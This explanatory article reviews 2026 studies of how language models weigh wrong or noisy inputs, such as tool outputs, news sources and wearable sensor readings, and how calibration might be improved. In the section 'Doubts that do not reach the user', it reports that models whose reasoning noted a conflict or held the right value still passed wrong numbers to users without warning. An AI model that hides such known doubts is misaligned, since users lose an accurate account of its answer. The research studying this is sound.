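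Fitness may still have changed when the difference is below the threshold. Someone who has started running three times a week is likely to get fitter, and a rise of 3 units on the watch fits that expectation even though it could be noise. The assistant can combine the measured change with this prior, using the same weighting it used for the reading of 34. Suppose such training raises VO2 max by 4 units on average, with an SD of 2, and the measured change of 3 has an SD of 4.2. The estimate is then a gain of 3.8 with an SD of 1.8, and the chance that fitness has improved at all is about 98%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from knowing that the person has been running.

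## What language models do with wrong or noisy inputs

A language model can run calculations like these on request. Nobody requests them in ordinary use, so it matters how much a model discounts a doubtful input without being asked. Several research groups tested this in 2026 by giving models wrong or irrelevant information and recording either how often the answers repeated it or the models' stated confidence. None used wearable data. Most used facts or arithmetic, where the right answer is easy to establish.

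### How often models repeat a wrong output

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents (a sub-agent), and a program that ran code. They let each tool work normally, then altered the part of its output that mattered for the answer. For example, a search for the German chancellor returned pages that named Olaf Scholz, who no longer holds the post. The code tool returned numbers too high or too low by a factor of up to two, and also reversed their sign in half of the problems.

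The adoption rate is the share of runs with a wrong tool output in which the model repeats that output in its final answer. A model that can't answer correctly on its own may have little alternative to the tool's output, so Yang and colleagues also calculated an override rate. This rate counts only items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Task | Right without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
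|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | Summaries of 45 documents | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 300 arithmetic problems | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The arithmetic results are the hardest to excuse because the four OpenAI models solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own. When the code tool returned a wrong number for a problem they could already solve, they repeated it 49% to 60% of the time.

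Models did catch some errors. They adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers that kept the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They also caught more errors when results were easy to check, adopting 13% of wrong results for additions and 57% for logarithms. Similarly, adoption of factual errors rose from 60% for facts that never change to 77% for facts that change quickly, and from 24% for well-known older papers to 55% for papers published after the models' training data ended. A watch that shows 38 for a true VO2 max of 44 makes an error that is hard to catch, because 38 looks plausible.

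The models still repeated nonsensical answers 12.6% of the time when Yang and colleagues replaced the right answer in the search results with the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

A high adoption rate isn't always a sign of bad judgement. The highest rate, 94.7%, came from a further test in which seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could read. The models got 99.2% of the questions right with unaltered reports and 40.3% when they had to guess without any report. Trusting the report was therefore sensible, and the models couldn't tell from reading it that someone had changed a sentence.

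To see whether stronger models do better, Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates ranged from 49% to 59%, and override rates from 33% to 40%. These rates are somewhat better than the average of the 14 models, but each model answered each question only once under corruption, and the 95% intervals for adoption are 20 to 25 points wide. We also can't infer from these results how the GPT-6 models now in ChatGPT behave.

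Whether a wrong number comes from a tool or from the user can greatly affect how often models adopt it. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong arithmetic results when these came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the user stated the same number in the question. For search results, the source made little difference (75.4% from the tool and 77.4% from the user). The comparison is imperfect because the models were instructed to use the code tool. Still, someone who types in a watch reading of 38 might get a more critical answer than someone whose assistant fetches it from a health data store, and testing one case wouldn't show how the assistant handles the other.

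### Doubts that do not reach the user

In search and code runs that ended with a wrong tool output, only 4.2% of final answers warned the user about it. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 53% of its search runs of this kind. Excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%.

The models often gave no warning even when their reasoning showed signs of doubt. Two of them, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, produce reasoning text that researchers can read in full. In code runs that ended with the wrong number, 88% and 96% of these texts mentioned a conflict, and 73% and 64% contained the right value. Yet the smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 cases and the larger in 12 of 173. The figures for the right value are stronger evidence of doubt than those for conflicts, because Yang and colleagues also counted remarks about rounding and formatting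 as conflicts, which overstates how often the reasoning text contained doubts about the number.

The instructions may have contributed, since they asked for a short answer on the final line, which left little room for a caveat there. But they didn't forbid one earlier in the reply, and Muse gave many warnings under the same search instructions. The finding means that developers of an assistant that reads health data can't assume users see the sensible doubts in its reasoning text.

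### An opaque predictor

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the errors themselves. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) used a tool that made its own mistakes, which brings the experiment closer to the case of a watch. The tool was a graph neural network, a model that classifies an item in a network partly from the items connected to it. An agent (a language model that can call tools before it answers) had to assign each research paper to one of 40 subjects. It received the paper's title and abstract and could request a label and a confidence figure from the tool.

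With Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, the agent's answer matched the network's label 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. The network was right for 71% of papers when most of their neighbours shared their subject, but for only 30% when most did not. The agent agreed with the network almost equally often in both groups. It could also request a score that, according to its instructions, was higher when the network was more likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, it made a single call and did not request the score. So if a vendor offers an error estimate through a separate request, assistants may often fail to make that request.

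The agent had reason to follow the network, because without any tool it classified only 16% to 42% of the papers correctly, which was worse than the network in every group. Wang and Vemuri overstate the loss in accuracy from deference when they put it at 12 to 22 percentage points. They compare the agent with an ideal selector that takes the right answer whenever any of several approaches found it. One of those approaches looked up the neighbours' known subjects, which the agent with the network could not do. An ideal selector also gets credit for lucky guesses. When Wang and Vemuri built selectors that used only the available signs of uncertainty, the best recovered between a sixth and a third of the gap.

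Two other models deferred to the network much less and did worse. Mistral-7B agreed with it 53% of the time and classified 32% of papers correctly, while OLMo-2-7B agreed 60% of the time and classified 36% correctly. The network alone classified 49% correctly. Overruling a tool improves a model's accuracy only if the model has information that the tool lacks.

### Whether deference grows with model size

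Wang and Vemuri found that larger models deferred more to the network. Average agreement with the network was 60% for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 97% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 98% for the 7-billion-parameter model. An even smaller version could hardly call the tool.

Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their 14 models include six pairs, each with a smaller model and a larger or more capable one from the same family. Across three tools, the larger model adopted wrong results less often in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The biggest difference was for Google's Gemma 4 on summaries, where the adoption rate was 61% for the 12-billion-parameter version and 23% for the 31-billion-parameter version. One exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS on arithmetic, where the larger model adopted slightly more wrong results.

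The two studies mostly tested models of different sizes. Wang and Vemuri's largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the smallest of known size in the other study had 12 billion. Much of the rise from 60% to 97% may simply be small models learning to use a tool properly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was 12 to 28 points less accurate than the network it consulted, so its disagreements with the network were mostly errors. The measures also differ, because agreement counts both right and wrong outputs while adoption counts only wrong ones.

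For sensors, the most important difference is probably what a model can check. A larger model knows more facts and makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, so it is better able to contradict a false search result, but it gains much less that would help it contradict a specialised classifier. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, progress in AI will make assistants better at rejecting false facts but will help them less with a watch reading, unless they have other data about the same person to compare it with.

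### When a bad tool is worse than none

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a tool that is sometimes wrong stops being worth using. They kept the agent, its instructions and its tools the same and varied only what the tools returned: accurate evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. When the tools returned no evidence, the agent had to answer from its own knowledge.

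| Task and model | Accurate tool | No evidence | Misleading tool | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

The first two rows are F1 scores, which measure how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one, and the others are percentages of right answers. The last column follows from the other three:

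break-even = (no evidence − misleading) / (accurate − misleading)

For an agent to do as well with a search tool as without it, the tool has to be accurate on a minimum share of questions, assuming that its results are misleading on all the others. This minimum is higher for GPT-4o than for Qwen2.5-7B because GPT-4o can answer more of the questions correctly without the tool.

The calculator row, from a pilot with 100 problems, is the most relevant to sensors because the errors were only about 10%, roughly a watch's typical error in VO2 max. These errors made most answers wrong because school mathematics has exact solutions, but a 10% error in someone's daily energy use would often leave the advice unchanged.

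The very low search scores came from a condition in which every page the agent opened was off topic. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, so it probably kept searching until it ran out of steps instead of believing something false. When the pages were plausible but wrong, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still far below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence. It scored 39.1 when only the first page was wrong and later ones were accurate. One bad reading among good ones may therefore do little harm, but a watch with a constant bias never gives an accurate reading to correct the error.

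Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it used more hedging words after its first search. It expressed doubt but still followed the misleading evidence.

### How evidence changes stated confidence

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how confident three versions of Qwen2.5-3B were in their wrong answers. One version had no tools, one had instructions for using a tool, and one had additional training in using it. To keep the difficulty equal, they counted only questions that all three versions got wrong.

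| Tool and question set | No tool | Instructions only | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a program with a mistake often stops with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and having searched makes the model more confident.

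That explanation is plausible, but the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics, so the difference could come partly from the subject. Access to code also made the model without extra training less accurate (48.6% on MATH-500, compared with 63.4% without the tool), so some of its lower confidence may reflect trouble with the tool. Even with code, average confidence in wrong answers never fell below 86.8%. A watch is like search in that it displays a number whether or not the strap was loose.

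Search results can also affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models a passage that contained the right answer, either alone or with two further passages. Further passages that supported a different answer made the models less accurate but left their average confidence about the same. Irrelevant passages raised their confidence. A calibrated model would have become less confident when given the conflicting passages and stayed equally confident when given the irrelevant ones.

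The second result suggests a risk for assistants that read whole health records: ten irrelevant metrics could make an answer sound better supported than one relevant metric would. Liu and colleagues tested this only with text, but it is consistent with Fowler's experience of giving ChatGPT a decade of data and confidently being given a grade of F.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They used two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and compared the model's internal activity in the two versions. They concentrated on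 cases where the model gave much higher confidence in its wrong answer than in the right one.

In each network, keeping only the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 internal connections reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. The components involved were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions. The pathway for recalling facts was longer and began in earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stated confidence depends mainly on the model having committed to an answer, and only weakly on whether that answer is right.

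They then weakened the ten most important components while the model rated its confidence. On questions about facts that were often obscure, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. It improved much less on multiple-choice exam questions. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because a model can have a low ECE without giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A partial check on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results.

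The cause of the bias is less clear. All these models had been trained to act as assistants, and earlier research has linked training on human ratings to overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues did not compare models before and after assistant training, so they could not tell whether it caused the bias.

Yang and colleagues found a related gap in three larger models, between the information a model held about an error and the answer it gave. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity distinguished correct from corrupted code outputs almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.993), even in runs where the model accepted the corrupted output. Strengthening that internal signal reduced how often Qwen3-30B accepted corrupted outputs from 58% to 45%, but its accuracy with those outputs rose only from 23% to 29%. At the strongest setting, its accuracy with correct outputs fell from 100%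 to 10%.

A model can probably detect such errors internally because it can roughly do the arithmetic itself. It can't check a VO2 max reading this way, so it would likely detect an error internally only if the reading were implausible or conflicted with other data.

### Instructions, labels and repeated checks

The easiest remedy is an extra instruction. Yang and colleagues tested three on six models. The first was to compare the tool's output with the model's existing knowledge, the second was to verify conflicting outputs with another tool call, and the third was to disclose conflicts to the user.

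| Instruction | Wrong search results adopted | Wrong summaries adopted | Wrong code results adopted | Accuracy with correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

Yang and colleagues prefer telling models to verify, because telling them to compare lowered their accuracy when the tool was right. In search, however, nearly all of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, probably because it searched less often. The other five models hardly changed. The loss was more widespread for summaries, where accuracy with correct reports fell in five of the six models. Whichever instruction they were given, the models still adopted at least two thirds of the wrong search results.

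Attaching a reliability label to each search result helped a little. When told to take the labels into account, the models adopted results marked "low" 70.3% of the time and those marked "high" 74.9% of the time. Without that instruction, the labels made no significant difference. This test used only bare labels, so it is weaker than experiments that vary a source's stated accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tried repeating a query to the tool and accepting its output only if the results were consistent. This helped Qwen2.5-7B somewhat and harmed Llama-3.1-8B. Even when the check rejected nearly all the misleading evidence, the gain was limited because the model was poor at answering without the tool. Repetition would also miss a consistent error. The faulty calculator in their pilot gave the same wrong result every time for the same sum, and a biased watch behaves similarly.

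### Training a model to state honest confidence

Yang and colleagues also tried to train models to rely less on false search results, with modest results. The best method trained models to prefer answers that resisted a false search result over answers that accepted it, and it lowered adoption of false results by one to five percentage points. Showing the models examples of good answers made them less accurate when the search results were correct, and it raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption of false results by about 10 points or more. No training set had more than a few hundred questions, so larger ones might work better.

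Xuan and colleagues trained for calibration instead. Their starting point was an existing reward that combines correctness with a penalty for misplaced confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, then:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The weakness of this reward is that an answer with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid all penalties by always reporting zero confidence. When Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward, its ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

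Their own version, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward, keeps right and wrong answers apart:

- right answer: reward = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: reward = −β₂ × q²

Here β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so giving up no longer pays. The formula also rewards honesty if the weights are chosen well. For a model that has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when:

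q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

With equal weights, the best confidence to state, q, equals the model's chance of being right, p. If both weights are 1 and that chance is 70%, the model's average reward is 1.19 when it states 70% and 1.10 when it states 100%. If β₁ were twice β₂, the best policy would be to state 82%, so a careless choice of weights would train the model to be overconfident.

With this reward, ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.303 and accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%. On questions unlike those in the training set, ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The improvement carried over to live web search and to mathematics with code, but ECE was still above 0.5 on the hardest mathematics problems.

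NOVA, the method of Liu and colleagues, teaches a model to judge the evidence before it states its confidence. It follows three rules:

- If the passages contradict each other, the model should fall back on its own knowledge.
- If some passages are irrelevant, it should ignore them.
- If no passage helps, it should again answer from its own knowledge.

To create training examples, Liu and colleagues had each model judge every passage, judge the set as a whole, answer the question and state its confidence. They kept only attempts that followed the rules and made correct judgements, then chose those with confidence closest to 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones. Training on about 2,000 examples was enough to lower average expected calibration error (ECE) across four models and four question sets from 0.405 to 0.296.

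Putting the rules into the instructions reduced it to 0.35, so half of the improvement needed no training. Training on answers and confidence figures without the judgements left it at 0.406, so the judgements seem to be the useful part. But 0.296 is still poor, and Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the level above which calibration is unsatisfactory.

### How far the results apply to sensors

| Study | Where the errors came from | Largest or strongest model tested |
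|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planted facts, claims and numbers | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 |
| Wang and Vemuri | The classifier's own mistakes | 7 billion parameters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Misleading pages, a faulty calculator | GPT-4o |
| Xuan and colleagues | Ordinary search results and code | 7 billion parameters |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly planted passages, some ordinary search results | 8 billion parameters |

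Researchers planted most of the errors, often in every output the model saw. A watch is usually a little wrong and only occasionally very wrong, so the rates at which models adopted these errors can't predict how often an assistant will mislead someone about their health. Many of the models were also far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The evidence that stronger models share the problem is mainly the 90 search questions and, less formally, Fowler's experience that both assistants treated his VO2 max estimate as accurate.

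Whether a model adopts an input is also the wrong measure for many sensor readings. If an assistant knows nothing about a person except a reading of 38, it should use that reading, and the mistake would be to state its conclusion too confidently. None of the five studies varied the amount of noise in a measurement and checked whether the model's confidence changed accordingly.

The comparison with having no tool does carry over, as the earlier VO2 max example shows. Suppose again that similar people average 42, with an SD of 8. An assistant that ignored the watch and assumed the average would have a typical error of 8 units. One that took an Apple Watch reading at face value would do slightly worse, with a typical error of about 8.5, because the bias of 6 and the SD of 6 combine (√(6² + 6²)). Correcting for the bias and combining the reading with the average would reduce the typical error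 to the 4.8 calculated earlier.

Xuan and colleagues' reward could in principle train a model in that treatment, since it needs only readings paired with laboratory results that show whether each answer was right. NOVA's advice to fall back on the model's own knowledge works less well for personal measurements. A model may have learned who painted a picture, but not a user's resting heart rate or VO2 max, so it can only supply an average for similar people.

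Suppose two devices measure someone's VO2 max and, after correction for bias, one reads 40 and the other 46. Under NOVA's rule for contradictory evidence, the assistant would discard both readings and answer with the average, 42, with an SD of 8. If each device has an independent error with an SD of 6, combining both readings with the average gives 42.8 with an SD of 3.7. The two estimates are nearly the same, but discarding the readings leaves the assistant with more than twice the uncertainty it would have if it used them.

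## Telling the model how reliable each input is

An assistant cannot allow for an error it doesn't know about, so an obvious remedy is to send each reading with its error rate. This helps only if the model then weights the reading correctly. Several groups tested this in 2026 on artificial problems with exact answers, such as exam questions and coin tosses. Small models barely used the accuracy figures. Two of the strongest models calculated with them almost perfectly, but only when the prompt contained every number they needed.

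### What a stated accuracy should do to an answer

Take an exam question with four options and a predictor that names the right one with probability r. When it is wrong, it picks one of the three wrong options at random. Suppose it names D. If D is right, the probability of that report was r. If another option is right, it was (1 − r)/3, because D is only one of the three wrong options the predictor could have picked. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3r/(1 − r), and its natural logarithm gives the change in the log-odds of D:

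shift in log-odds = log(3r / (1 − r))

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A predictor with 25% accuracy is only guessing, so the shift is zero. At 95% accuracy, its prediction multiplies the odds by 57, which is a shift of 4.04. At 5%, the shift is −1.85, because a prediction that is nearly always wrong is evidence against whatever it names.

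Sleep staging also has four options. The Oura Ring labelled 76% of epochs correctly in the Boston study, which would give each of its labels a likelihood ratio of 9.5 if its errors were spread evenly across the other three stages. Real trackers make some errors more often than others. The Apple Watch in that study seems to have labelled a lot of deep sleep as light sleep, so an assistant would need separate error rates for each stage.

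### Small models hardly use the figure

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compares this formula with the behaviour of two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. For each model, the researchers picked one option, right or wrong, in each of 200 exam questions and told the model that a predictor of a given accuracy had named it. Each model answered every question 200 times at each stated accuracy, and the researchers measured how much more often it chose the named option than it did without the report.

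| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Even when the prompt described a predictor that was only guessing, its report multiplied the odds of the named option by about 15 in Qwen and 5 in Gemma. Few real sensors are worse than chance, so the rows below 25% matter less for health data. But as the stated accuracy rose from 25% to 95%, the shift towards the named option should have grown by 4.04, and it grew by only 1.29 in Qwen and 0.32 in Gemma.

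Qwen's shift at 95% is almost exactly right, but only because its nearly flat line happens to cross the correct curve there. A developer who tested it only with accurate sources would have wrongly concluded that it used the reliability figure well.

Both models moved away from an option when told that a professor thought the answer was "not (X)", with a shift of −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. They did not infer from a low accuracy figure that they should do the same. Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved both models slightly towards the suggested option (0.44). A warning not to rely on a retrieved passage reduced its influence by 1 to 2 units but did not remove it.

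Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues suggest that training could cause this. They trained a tiny network on made-up questions and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a worthless one. Afterwards it followed the worthless source too. They don't know how Qwen and Gemma were trained, so this is only a possible explanation. They also didn't test larger models, because generating hundreds of answers per question would have been too expensive.

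### Track records and names

An assistant should give less weight to a report from a less accurate source, and should abandon that report sooner when new data contradict it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested both effects with coin tosses. They told models that a source with a record of 95% or 55% accuracy had reported a probability of heads, then showed them sixteen new tosses.

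Of the six models tested (8 to 32 billion parameters), only Qwen3-32B did both. It initially followed the good source almost fully and the poor one somewhat less (slopes of 0.99 and 0.82). After the new tosses, it retained 83% of the good source's report and 45% of the poor one's. Qwen3-8B accepted both reports equally at first but gave up the poor one much faster. Llama-3.1-8B treated the two sources alike at both stages.

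The wording of the question mattered too. Llama revised a reported probability when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, but didn't revise it at all when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, although the two questions have the same answer. Good results with one phrasing are therefore weak evidence that a model will do well with another.

An assistant often gets only the name of a source, such as "Apple Watch", and has to know from its training how accurate that source is. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this with news outlets. They asked 13 models numerical questions, then told them that a named outlet had given a certain answer and asked again. In nearly 670,000 trials, how much the models revised their answers had almost nothing to do with the outlet's reliability. When two outlets differed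 in reliability, the more reliable one caused the larger revision on the same question in only 51% or 52% of cases, depending on the model.

An outlet's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones. This fits the earlier evidence that progress helps most with errors a model can check for itself. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current assistants may do better.

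The problem was partly the models' limited knowledge of the outlets. When asked to rate each outlet first, they gave ratings that correlated only moderately with expert ratings (0.41). They also made limited use of their own ratings, which correlated at 0.46 with the size of the revisions. Rating the source first still helped, and it adds only a sentence to the prompt. For a watch, developers can avoid relying on the model's recall by supplying the published error.

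Models do respond to plainer signs that information is second-hand. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same sentence either as something they had "learned" or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 model configurations, the sentence changed the model's probability by 2 to 9 percentage points less when "someone said" it. Nobody knows the correct reduction for these everyday sentences, so the experiment can't show whether the reduction was large enough.

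### Thirty nights or one average

An app can send an assistant thirty nightly readings or only their average with the note "30 nights". Li and colleagues found that models may treat a list and a summary very differently even when both contain the same evidence. They showed nine models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a sentence giving the number of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and calculated how many of them carried the same weight with the model as the old evidence. The correct number is 64 for both the list and the sentence.

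The models gave the list as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as much as 9 to 151, depending on the model and the question. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest. If an assistant behaves the same way, it could give last night's reading too much weight against a month of nightly values, or too little against a monthly average.

Reasoning largely removed the problem. When three of the models wrote down the old counts and added the new ones before answering, they weighted 64 tosses as if there were 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

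### Three warnings from one sensor

Resting heart rate, heart-rate variability and a readiness score can all come from the same optical sensor. Suppose each is a 65% accurate sign of an oncoming illness, and the chance of illness was 50% beforehand. If all three warn of illness and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 86%. If they always share the same error, they count as one warning and the chance is 65%. The actual chance is probably between these two figures.

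Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test for exactly this range. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that gave three reports each. Every report was 65% accurate. The researchers varied how strongly the errors within a source were correlated, and stated the correlation and all the other numbers in the prompt, so each problem had one correct probability. The table applies their weights to three agreeing reports from one source, starting from 50%:

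| Correlation of errors | Correct weight, in independent reports | Correct probability | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 | Probability it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 | 79% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 | 86% |

Haiku gave the reports too much weight throughout, and treated three copies of one report almost like three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, and its most common answer was the prior. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct answer in all but three of their 5,952 answers.

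The difference may be due as much to reasoning as to the models themselves. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning off. Haiku could still do some working out in its reply. In a later run, an instruction not to show any reasoning cut Haiku's average reply from 189 tokens to 15 and its exact answers from 375 to 75 out of 998.

Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to count each source only once, to prevent double counting, can do more harm than good. With fully correlated reports, the instruction reduced Haiku's typical error from about 18 percentage points to 3. With independent reports, Opus and Sol had been almost exactly right, but they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, which raised their typical error to 21 points. A note that copies add no information, but that different reports from one source may, did almost no harm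 to any of the four models and helped a little in some cases.

Nobody seems to have published the correlation between the errors of a readiness score and those of its inputs, so an assistant would have to rely on a verbal description. When one of four verbal levels of dependence replaced the exact figures, Opus and Sol matched the full calculation in only 319 and 435 of 998 problems, down from all 998. Without the numbers, they were unlikely to match it every time. But Opus's weight for an agreeing source at a correlation of 0.3 rose only from 1.70 to 1.86, so a rough description of the overlap may still be useful.

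### Reports that repeat other reports

Repeated reports are easier to deal with if each one records where it came from (its provenance). Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave models reports with this record. In one problem, the question is whether a valve is open, and the prior is 65%. Ava, who has made 8 correct and 2 incorrect measurements, reports that it is open. Cleo then reports the same, but she cites Ava's report and says that she took no new measurement.

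The researchers treat Ava's accuracy as unknown and update it from her record, which gives (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%. Her report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the probability that the valve is open is 85%. Cleo's report adds no information, so a model that treated it as a second measurement of the same quality would wrongly put the probability at 94%.

Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, had trouble with this even after training on 4,000 sets of such problems. After eight repeated reports that contained no new evidence, their log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" drifted by about 1, enough to turn 85% into 94%. They also responded to a copy almost as they did to a new measurement, scoring 0.03 and 0.07 on a scale where 1 is the correct difference in response.

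Huang and colleagues then added training that penalised any change after a copy and rewarded the right change after new evidence. The drift fell by about 90% and the scores rose to 0.78 and 0.77. The models improved much less with priors and track records that had not appeared in training, so they had learned to follow the citations better than to do the arithmetic.

A simple program that read the same prompts and followed the citations did better than either model, calculating the exact answer in all 16,800 cases. This was easy for a program because the prompts had a fixed format, but data from a watch also have a fixed format.

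### Uncertainty lost between steps

Assistants increasingly work in several steps. For example, one model call might summarise a month of sleep, a second plan the next week's training and a third write the message to the user. *LProp* (2026) reports that when a step passes on its result without its uncertainty, later steps treat a tentative judgement as an established fact and miss chances to check it.

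Suppose the first step concludes, with 70% confidence, that someone is sleeping badly. The second step estimates an 80% chance that a lighter training week would help a bad sleeper and a 30% chance that it would help a good one. The chance that it will help this person is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. If the first step passes on only "sleeps badly", the second will output 80%.

Passing on "70%" corrects this calculation, but some later ones also need the reason for the doubt. For example, the first step might have given 70% because the watch was new. If the user then mentions that they have worn the same ring for years, the second step can revise the 70% only if its input includes that reason. *LProp* similarly notes that confidence scores leave out the alternatives a later step would need, while full descriptions make the input longer and more expensive.

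*UProp* (2025) also studies how uncertainty travels through an agent's decisions. Many existing methods focus on the model's own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several, such as asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers, or asking the model how confident it is. Like repeated tool calls, repeated questions can't reveal a biased sensor. A few methods combine the model's uncertainty with that of its tools. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), most benchmarks of agents' abilities check only whether the agent completes its task, not whether it warns when it is likely to fail.

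### From a bare number to a calculation

A tool that looks up someone's VO2 max could return this:

```json
{"vo2_max": 38}
```

It could also return the information an assistant needs to judge the number. The identifying details and wear time here are invented, but the error figures come from the Series 10 study described earlier:

```json
{
  "quantity": "VO2 max",
  "value": 38,
  "unit": "mL/kg/min",
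  "method": "estimated from pulse and movement",
  "device": "Apple Watch Series 10",
  "software": "watchOS 27.0",
  "date": "2026-11-30",
  "average_wear_hours_per_day": 14,
  "bias_corrected_value": 44,
  "likely_range_95": [32, 56],
  "error_source": "35 adults, mostly young and very fit",
  "same_sensor_as": ["resting heart rate", "heart-rate variability"]
}
```

The device and software version let the assistant notice when either changes, since that could look like a change in fitness. The wear time indicates whether the watch had enough data, and the last field helps the assistant avoid counting one sensor several times. Apple Health already stores the identifying details, but the error range would have to come from the maker or from a table of validation studies kept by the assistant's developer. An independent table would be safer, since Epic's own accuracy figures for its sepsis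 model turned out to be optimistic.

All this detail makes the input longer, and in one of the experiments on search results, irrelevant passages made models more confident. A developer could describe a device once instead of repeating the description with each of thirty readings.

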